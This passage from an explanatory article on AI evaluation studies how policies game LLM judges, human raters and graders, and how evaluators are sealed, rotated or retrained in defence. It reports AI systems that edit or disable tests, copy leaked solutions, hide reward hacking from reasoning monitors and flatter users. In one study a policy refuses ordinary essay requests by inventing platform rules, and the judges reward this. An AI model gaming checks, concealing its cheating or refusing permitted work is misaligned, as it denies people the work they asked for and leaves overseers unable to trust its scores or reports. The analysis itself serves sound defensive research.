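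Fatigue or a change of mood could produce these patterns without any influence from an AI system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* distinguishes such changes within a person from stable differences between people, which earlier annotator research mostly studied. Choosing a balanced group of raters at the start addresses only the stable differences.

### Dividing the exposure

Rotating raters limits how much of one system's output each person sees. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chatbot answers to rate and can divide them among 10 people or 100. The table compares the two teams under invented assumptions about how exposure affects raters.

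| | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per rater | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average excess score if each answer read adds 0.001 points of leniency | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average excess score if leniency climbs to 0.5 points over the first 50 answers and then stops | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Chance that the team includes someone open to a trick that works on 1% of people | 10% | 63% |
| Practice ratings needed, at 50 per person | 500 | 5,000 |

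If leniency builds up steadily, the larger team removes nine-tenths of the error. If it builds up quickly and then levels off, most of the error remains, because 100 answers are enough for nearly the full effect. A lab would then have to rotate judges after a handful of answers, which is hardly practical. Temkit found that LLM judges level off after as few as five earlier questions, and Velez and colleagues found that more exposure brought no more persuasion. But nobody seems to have measured how leniency grows with exposure in people rating AI outputs. A lab could measure this by randomly assigning raters to read different amounts of a system's work before they all grade the same new items.

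The larger team also exposes ten times as many people. If a trick permanently changes the judgment of one person in a hundred, such people will handle an expected 1% of the answers on either team. The small team will probably include nobody who is vulnerable, but a vulnerable member would handle a tenth of the labels. The large team will probably include someone vulnerable, whose mistakes would affect only a hundredth of the labels. Spreading the work therefore prevents one person from corrupting a large share of the dataset, but on average it harms more people. The damage could also spread beyond their own labels if they go on to train colleagues or write the grading guidelines.

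Rotating raters does little about weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Training optimises against the raters' pooled feedback, so a trick that works on most new raters will keep earning rewards however often they are replaced. A long-serving rater might have learned to spot the trick.

Changing the team of raters also makes scores harder to compare, as replacing an LLM judge does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) advises programmes to have raters overlap and never to compare raw averages when the roster has changed. If old and new raters grade some of the same answers, the lab can estimate how their scores differ and correct for it.

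The effect of changing raters depends on the question. In that study, reviewers differed in strictness on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly differed on whether a particular event, such as a frozen video, had occurred. A reviewer could also be strict on one kind of question and lenient on another, so one overall correction for each reviewer may not be enough.

### Returning inspectors and rotating auditors

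Other fields have more experience with judges who grow too familiar with what they judge. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, published in 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had personally audited the same factory before, and when their team had less experience or training. Replacing a familiar auditor with a novice could therefore cancel the benefit of rotation. The study was observational, so other differences between factories that saw the same auditor again and those that did not could explain some of the effect of familiarity.

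Financial auditing offers evidence on compulsory rotation. In China, as in the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied the Chinese rule in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) by counting how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the old partner's last year. Partners may take more care when they know that a successor will soon see their work.

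American evidence is less favourable. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used confidential data from the US audit regulator. They found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audit hours rose after a rotation, which is consistent with new partners having to learn about the client. If familiarity does not reduce audit quality, rotation adds work for little benefit.

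These cases apply only in part to people who rate AI answers. One of the main reasons for rotating auditors is that they can befriend a client or hope to keep its business, but a rater who reads anonymous answers has no such relationship to protect. The pressure on a rater's particular weaknesses may be much stronger than on a factory inspector's, because the chatbot is trained on thousands of the rater's verdicts. A rater's feel for a chatbot's habits may also be hard to write down, whereas a new audit partner can read the previous partner's files.

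The Chinese result suggests a measure that needs little rotation. A lab could tell its raters that someone else will regrade a random sample of their work, and keep some experienced people on the team to recognise tricks they have seen before. Newcomers could grade the same sample without seeing the earlier scores. Comparing the scores would show whether the two groups differed, but the lab would still need a trusted label to tell which was right.

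Comparing the groups cannot reveal a change that happened in both. *Reliability of AI Agents* has to assume that its reviewers did not all drift in the same direction, because that would look the same as a change in the AI system. This assumption is harder to defend when new raters have been using chatbots at home, since they may already be used to the style they are supposed to judge afresh.

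## Sealed graders and held-out judges

Resetting and rotating evaluators limits what they absorb from a policy, while isolation limits what the policy can reach. The first part of isolation, access isolation, stops the policy from changing the evaluator's files, tests, prompt or memory. The second, information isolation, stops the evaluator's verdicts from reaching the policy through training or developers' choices. A school that locks away its exam papers and marks has access isolation, but it lacks information isolation if its teachers can see which answers earned marks and coach the next class to write them.

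### Locking the grading machinery

An agent that can run code may be able to edit the program that grades it or find the answers it is supposed to work out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used language models to search its past test logs for such behaviour. Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the results into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Both categories include behaviour that breaks no explicit rule, because CAISI's concern is whether the score still measures the intended skill.

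Some agents cheated on benchmarks by looking up the answers. On puzzles from hacking contests, CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough and copying the secret string that counts as the solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, OpenAI's o3 fetched a newer version of the code that already fixed the bug. Confirmed cases of successful cheating made up 4.8% of the logs on one security benchmark and less than 1% on the hacking puzzles and the software bugs. The true rates may be higher, since the search could have missed cases.

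Failed attempts were much more common. Several models edited the tests for a software bug so that their code would pass. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends this kind of separation more widely. It advises evaluators to stop agents from editing anything used in scoring, remove leftover files that reveal the solution, limit internet access, and add checks that the agent doesn't know about. How much to restrict depends on the task, since an agent that can't use legitimate tools will look less capable than it is. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but it lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites.

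An LLM judge needs the same protection. Its prompt, notes and past cases are usually stored as files, and a policy that could edit them could corrupt the judge without having to produce persuasive outputs.

### What a sealed grader still has to read

A sealed grader still reads the policy's output, so the policy can still exploit its errors. In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. It switched off the check instead, and the unmodified tests passed even though the bug was still there.

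On the security benchmark, agents had to use a particular software flaw to cause a visible effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. The grader correctly recorded that the server had stopped responding, but it could not detect how the agent had caused this.

Hidden tests catch some of these tricks. Suppose an agent must write a program that doubles any number, and the tests it can see use 2, 3 and 5. A program that just lists the answers 4, 6 and 10 will pass those tests but fail a hidden test that uses 7. CAISI also suggests adding an LLM judge that checks whether the agent broke any rules. That judge has to read what the agent did, which exposes it to tricks such as the impersonation in DeepMind's debate experiment.

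Sealing a judge and giving it a fresh context for each item blocks most of the ways a policy could change the judge. The policy can still exploit the judge's existing flaws, but it gets better at this only if it receives information about the verdicts.

### Choosing the best of many useless models

A held-out judge never supplies rewards, but developers may be tempted to release the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) that it scores highest, or to keep the training settings that seem to raise its scores. The final policy then depends on the judge's scores, including the mistaken ones, so the judge's score for that policy is no longer an independent measurement.

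The simplest part of this problem is luck. If 1,000 models answer 4,000 true-or-false questions at random, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score typically differs from that by about 0.8 percentage points. The best model will score about 53%, then fall back to about 50% on new questions.

If developers fix the list of *k* models before seeing any scores, a standard inequality limits the damage. With *n* questions,

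P(some score is wrong by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

For 1,000 models and 4,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 points of its true value. For a million models the margin grows only to 4.7 points, so picking the winner from a fixed list adds little error if the test is large.

The inequality fails when later models depend on earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how badly it can fail, using a simple attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning contest. A contestant submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question as a final entry. Each surviving set is only about 0.6 percentage points better than chance on these particular questions, but the vote combines these small advantages. The table gives approximate scores for a test of 4,000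 questions.

| Random entries submitted | Best single entry | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 81% | 50% |

Few developers would do this deliberately, but a team does much the same thing when it tries hundreds of small changes and combines the ones that raise the score.

### Reusable holdouts

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how to reuse one test set and still get reliable results. They started from the fact that each answer from the test reveals a limited amount of information. If the analyst has learned at most *b* bits from the test set, and any plan fixed in advance has a probability *β* of giving a misleading result, then a plan based on those bits has a probability of at most 2^*b* × *β*. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints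 reveals at most 4 bits, so a 0.1% risk becomes at most 1.6%. Ten such choices, each building on the last, can reveal 40 bits. Since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, the limit is then far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Their main method, Thresholdout, reveals less about the hidden test set, or holdout, by answering from the training set whenever it can. When an analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, the program computes it on both sets. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

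Suppose the analyst asks *m* questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − *β*, every answer will be within *τ* of the truth until *B* of the questions have involved overfitting, provided that the holdout contains on the order of

(ln(*m*/*β*) / *τ*²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))}

examples. The total number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so it can be enormous. The number that overfit is much more restricted. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only about as many of those as the square of the holdout's size.

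Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with coin-flip labels, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for features that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, then combined the best 500 into one model. The model scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout because the analyst had already used that holdout to choose the features. With Thresholdout, the same procedure gave an estimate within about four points of the true accuracy.

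The formal guarantee has much stricter requirements than the experiment. With the theorem's constants, handling 1,000 questions with a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence requires about 1.7 million holdout examples for each overfitting question in the budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment and did not intend the theoretical values for direct use.

### The Ladder

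A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every entry, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt exploit this with a rule they call the Ladder. A contestant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by some margin *η*. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the previous best again. If *Rₜ* is the error rate on display after entry *t*, the rule is

*Rₜ* = the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of *η*, if it is below *Rₜ*₋₁ − *η*;
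*Rₜ* = *Rₜ*₋₁ otherwise.

With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve only about 100 times, so a contestant who submits a million entries still sees only about 100 different numbers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score for the best of *k* entries is very likely to be wrong by no more than the order of

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*). On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows far faster with the number of entries.

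In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard, but the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. When Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 entries, the Ladder gave almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard, with no statistically significant differences. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so the rerun tested whether the Ladder interferes with honest competition, not whether it prevents cheating.

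Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a lab where five teams each query a held-out judge and share their results.

Both methods assume that the answer key is right and that scores are off only because of which questions happen to be on the test. An LLM judge also makes errors that don't average out. If it overrates confident prose, it will tend to score the more confident of two equally good checkpoints higher, and a longer test will make that result more certain. Limiting how often developers see the judge's scores slows their selection of checkpoints that benefit from such errors, but does not correct the errors.

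Using a judge to select checkpoints applies less optimization pressure than training against it. Choosing among 16 checkpoints uses the judge once for each, whereas a training run may use it to score hundreds of thousands of outputs. A judge that developers have used for a few choices may therefore still reveal a problem that the training judge misses, but they need a separate judge for the final measurement.

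### New questions, same judge

Developers often test a policy on questions left out of its training. This guards against memorised answers, but not against tricks that work on the judge. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a clear example while training four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and supplied the reward.

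Su also tracked the model on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions that never entered training. GPT-4o accepted around 5% of the model's answers for about 400 steps, then rose to accepting about 95% over the next few hundred. None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar.

The model had not learned the answers. In a snapshot of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the model's answers, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. About 85% of the accepted answers did not contain it. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3% of the model's answers, and 8.0% of all the answers had contained the reference. The snapshot's 31.3% acceptance rate is much lower than the 95% on the training curve, so the two figures should not be combined.

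Searching for the reference answer is a crude check, since a correct paraphrase could fail it. But the gap was far larger than in the other models Su checked. Random error by the judge doesn't explain the gap either, because grading the same answers five times gave acceptance rates between 32% and 34%.

The policy had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points, bold type and invented "Key context" sections. Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers in a more structured style without changing their content, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate for those answers rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that increase could have come from the reformatting model adding correct facts, but the score for the policy's own answers on HotpotQA fell by four points.

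GPT-4o supplied the training reward and also graded the held-out SimpleQA questions, so the same formatting worked in both training and testing. Giving GPT-4o the reference answer did not prevent the mistake. Su's simple text search exposed the trick, and a held-out judge with different weaknesses might have done so too.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. The new prompt may be harder to exploit. But the original problem appeared in only one of 16 runs, and the new judge, like the old one, grades both training and evaluation, so another trick could go unnoticed in the same way.

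### Tricks that fool several judges

A held-out judge helps only if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests such as essay writing, where nobody can look up the correct answer. The researchers had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9 as the gold standard, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained policies against each frozen judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

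Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon earned almost perfect scores from them. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b, the held-out judge, rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. In this case the held-out judge worked as intended, because the fall in its scores exposed the exploitation.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges appeared, from their scores alone, to do much better. The training judge gave them almost perfect scores, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, with a sharp increase after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

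When the researchers then read the answers, they found that a Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then added a false marker for the end of its response, praised its own refusal and made up a rule banning what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the grading prompt several times to warn gpt-oss-120b about the trick, but it still gave these answers high scores.

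The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training, with different questions and a different grading format. On the creative-writing questions in Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put this small model ahead of Gemini 2.5. A policy trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers used similar tricks to reach 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on harder general questions.

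The transfer was uneven. The first Llama policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's harder questions, and policies based on two Qwen models did not match its success on the benchmark. But the results show that a judge from another company, given new questions, may completely fail to detect a trick.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the successful reasoning judges had trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its grades. Without that step, the policies again did badly with gpt-oss-120b. This is probably because a judge that closely imitates the gold standard rejects any trick the gold standard would reject, so the tricks that survive training are those that fool both. If so, making the training judge more like the held-out judge improves the training signal but makes the held-out judge less likely to catch what goes wrong.

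Standard tests of the judges did not predict the large difference between the policies trained with them. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion (89.3 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement). Reading a sample of answers exposed the trick. For tasks like these, developers should therefore combine a held-out judge with a different kind of check, such as having people read the outputs.

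### Training on a warning signal

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This reasoning is useful evidence as long as the model has no incentive to make it look good. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training creates that incentive. It analyses an existing run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its reward.

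Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the suspicious features. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned in the reasoning would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would see fewer references to cheating and might conclude that the model was cheating less.

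In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A held-out judge can lose its value in the same way. If developers respond to a problem it reveals by adding its score to the reward, the policy will learn to satisfy it. They can instead use the warning to find and repair the fault in training, and keep the judge's score out of the reward. This still leaks some information, since they will probably keep making repairs until the judge no longer detects a problem.

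### Private tests that leak

A test can leak even if nobody publishes its questions in advance. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between an evaluator who wants AI systems to be broadly capable and a developer who wants a high score. Each knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer will concentrate on those and may neglect everything else.

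If the evaluator instead draws one task at random and keeps the full set private, the developer has to prepare for any task that might come up. Its best strategy is to maximise average performance over the tasks it expects. This can encourage work on skills that the evaluator doesn't know how to test, as long as the developer thinks they might be on the test. The closer the developer's expectations are to what society needs, the smaller the loss.

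However, a score based on one task is very noisy. Using *k* tasks reduces the variance of the score to roughly 1/*k* of its former value, but it also shows the developer *k* tasks per round. After *t* rounds, the loss from specialising is at most

4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + |*F*|),

where |*F*| is the number of possible tasks and *B* is the largest difference that a change of model can make to the score on any task. With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed each week, this limit reaches 17% of its maximum after 10 weeks and 51% after a year. With one task a week, it reaches only 12% after a year, though each score is much less reliable. These figures are upper limits under simplified assumptions, so they don't predict how quickly a real test would leak.

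Replacing old questions with similar new ones does not solve this problem. Suppose a private test contains only maths questions in English. Even if the evaluator writes new ones every month, the developer will learn that other subjects and languages never appear. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator also has to move the mix of tasks closer to what people need. User complaints and regular audits can show gaps in what the test covers.

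Truong and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation based on results from MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. The simulation had 400 tasks that drew on eight skills. Four skills were hidden from the evaluator, which started with only the 90 tasks that needed none of them. Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator shifted a tenth or a fifth of the test's weight toward neglected areas each round, the loss peaked and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the mix, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

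The model assumes that every task measures performance correctly. A formatting trick like the one in Su's run would work just as well on new tasks, so the evaluator would have to change the judge too.

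## Evaluators that learn from the systems they judge

Developers can keep an evaluator up to date by retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. It may then learn to reject tricks that a frozen evaluator would keep accepting. But retraining also lets the policy's outputs influence the standard the policy has to meet, which can make the learning riggable.

### The update loop

To update a reward model, developers sample outputs from the current policy, usually two answers to each prompt. A person or a stronger model picks the better answer in each pair. The developers then retrain the reward model on these choices and resume training the policy against the new version.

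Suppose a policy has learned to end its essays with "I have checked every fact" because the reward model overrates that sentence. Many of the newly sampled pairs will contain one essay with the sentence and one without. If the labeller ignores the sentence and picks the better essay, the new labels will not favour essays that include it, and the reward model retrained on them will stop rewarding it.

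In periodic retraining, developers repeat this loop at intervals and freeze the reward model in between. In adversarial training, a model also searches for outputs that the evaluator overrates, and the developers retrain the evaluator to score them lower. In continuous joint updating, the evaluator and the policy change together throughout training. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes systems that merge the training of both into a single step. Joint updating gives the evaluator the least time to become outdated, but it also leaves the least time to test a new version before the policy trains against it.

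### Four rounds with an incorruptible labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied periodic retraining in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers and served as the gold standard. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

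In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the version it started as. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base version each time kept a positive gold score even at high divergence.

The researchers compared several ways of using old labels. Keeping all of them produced the highest gold scores, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample of old and new labels did slightly better than the latest labels alone. Keeping everything gives the fourth reward model four times as much data, which could explain much of its lead. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels also beat the first-round one, and the amount of data can't explain that because both had labels for 1,000 instructions. The later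 labels covered outputs from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, and learning from those outputs evidently helped.

Restarting the policy from its base version each round was the most robust choice. Each trained policy was then used only to produce material for the next reward model. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, partly because long training had narrowed the range of its outputs. Starting each round from a blend of earlier and later weights brought steady improvement, but the results remained worse than with restarting, and the worst runs did not recover. A better evaluator may therefore come too late for a policy that has already trained on a bad one. Restarting avoids this problem but discards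 whatever the policy learned legitimately.

Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models is a possible substitute for storing all the labels. It brought no clear gain with reward models of 70 million parameters, but with models of 160 million it came close to the results of storing all the labels.

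The labeller in this study could not be corrupted. Its weights never changed, and its labels were correct by definition because it was also the gold standard. Every new reward model started from the same checkpoint, so the only evaluator state that passed between rounds was a pool of correct labels. The study therefore measures the benefit of learning without its main risk. With human labellers, the gains might stop sooner or turn into losses.

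### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Periodic retraining can correct an evaluator's error only after the policy has found it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate model to look for errors first. It searched for answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly, on the theory that such disagreement usually means the first is wrong. Human annotators checked samples from searches that targeted three leading reward models. Depending on the reward model, they agreed in 79% to 100% of cases that the answer the reward model preferred was the worse one.

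The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. Their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that their performance declined later.

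Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples resembled one another. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The procedure also can't find an error that both reward models share, because their scores will agree.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a frozen reward model with a second evaluator that learns. In the first stage, a model, the Hacker, searches for answers that the reward model overrates, while a small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise them. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) rather than the answers themselves, and estimates the probability *A* that an answer is genuine. The Hacker gets a higher reward when it deceives the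 Auditor, so each pushes the other to improve. The Auditor also keeps training on old tricks that it once missed, which stops it from forgetting them.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score *R* after the Auditor has adjusted it:

*R*_gated = *R* × *A*^γ.

With γ = 2, an answer that scores 10 keeps 8.1 points if the Auditor assigns a 90% probability that it is genuine, but only 0.4 if that probability is 20%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

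| Reward used in training | Sycophancy rate | Average length of a response, in tokens | Coding answers that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
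| Frozen reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor achieved this with almost no loss of quality. The policy scored 78.6 for helpfulness, compared with 79.2 under the ordinary reward model, and solved slightly more of the coding problems.

The last two rows of the table use the same Hacker, so the difference between them comes from the Auditor. The Auditor is more likely to help because it uses information that the reward model's single score discards than because it supervises continuously, as Beigi and colleagues suggest. On a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. Beigi and colleagues describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, but the Auditor is also a one-time fix, because it stays frozen throughout the second stage.

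In both methods, the evaluator finishes learning before the final policy starts training, so the policy can't corrupt it. The experiments are good evidence for teaching an evaluator with deliberate attacks, but they don't test whether it should keep learning from the policy it judges.

Label quality mattered even here. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, and an Auditor trained to treat them as cheating would penalise good work. Beigi and colleagues therefore filtered the examples, and without the filter the rate of gaming in code rose from 18.4% to 27.9%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers fairly well, but Auditors did only a little better than guessing when transferred between code and the other two areas. The method needs access to the reward model's internals and does not address errors that come from the preference data itself.

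### Fooled labels and shared errors

Return to the policy that claims to have checked every fact. Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good essays where only one makes the claim, and they choose that essay with probability *p*. Under the usual preference formula, the retrained reward model will learn to give the sentence a bonus of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 40%, the bonus is −0.41 and the policy will drop the sentence, whereas if *p* is 60%, the bonus is +0.41 and the policy will use the sentence more. More labels make the estimate more precise in both cases, but they don't turn a positive bonus into a negative one.

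The policy also affects how much an evaluator can learn from the labels. If a fraction *q* of the policy's essays contain the sentence, then 2*q*(1 − *q*) of randomly sampled pairs have it in only one essay. That is half the pairs when *q* is 50%, but only 2% when *q* is 99%. Once nearly every essay uses a trick, the newest labels contain almost no evidence about it. Older labels, from when the policy used the trick less, can supply the missing comparisons.

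Keeping old labels also keeps any mistakes labellers made when a trick fooled them, even if the policy is restarted. If owners record who labelled each pair and which version of the policy wrote it, they can later delete a suspect batch and retrain, which is the closest a learning evaluator comes to a reset.

The survey by Wang and colleagues attributes reward hacking to three forces: the compression of human aims into a simple score, the pressure of optimisation, and mutual adaptation between evaluator and policy. According to the survey, updating the evaluator keeps it accurate as the policy changes. But if the two adapt only to each other, as can happen in systems with no outside labeller, they may settle on a shortcut that the policy exploits and the evaluator rewards. The policy's reward will then be high and the evaluator will agree with its own training data, so neither measure will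 reveal the problem.

The survey's main example is URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and evaluator. The model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary. Tan and colleagues similarly found that self-rewarding models reinforce their confident mistakes. Both results concern systems that label their own work, so they are weaker evidence about evaluators that learn from independent labels.

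Wang and colleagues recommend anchoring the loop to outside preferences or making the evaluator compete with the policy. In APO, for example, a reward model and a language model train in alternation as opponents, so the reward model is trained to detect the policy's tricks instead of accepting them. Competition can also lead a policy to hide its cheating. The survey cites an experiment on coding agents where, much as in Google's training run, a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept cheating but hid its intentions. Someone would have to notice the hidden cheating before the monitor could be updated on it.

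### User votes and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

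A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the user signal adds 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal has the rest, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.4 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, so training rewards it even though neither signal's scoring has changed.

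OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Three days after the release was complete, the company began restoring the earlier version.

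The user trial could not serve as an independent check on the model. OpenAI relies partly on votes in such trials, so users' preference for agreeable answers could raise both the model's reward in training and its results in the trial. The expert testers were much closer to an independent check. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns like theirs even when the trial results look good.

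The episode is better described as a bad design choice than as corruption. The combined reward did become a worse judge, so the episode might count as corruption under a literal reading of the definition. But OpenAI's staff caused this by changing the mix of signals, and they could reverse the change. Neither of the company's two accounts suggests that the model's flattery had lowered users' standards, or that a reward model had deteriorated by learning from flattering answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The new mix let the policy exploit a weakness that people already had.

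While the update was live, users were voting on its flattering answers. If those votes had entered the data for a later reward model, they could still have corrupted that model long after the update was gone.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured a similar conflict between signals. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's answer. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The reward model seemed to work very well at first, because its average scores across ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts.

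The researchers then combined this reward model with others for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). With a weight of 0.1, it increased hearts by 9.7% in a live trial. With a weight of 0.3, it increased them by 28%, but helpfulness scores fell further. Safety scores fell in both cases. Too much optimisation for hearts could also produce a repetitive farewell, "Bye! Sending Love!" The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this behaviour because none of the ten versions had been trained to maximise hearts.

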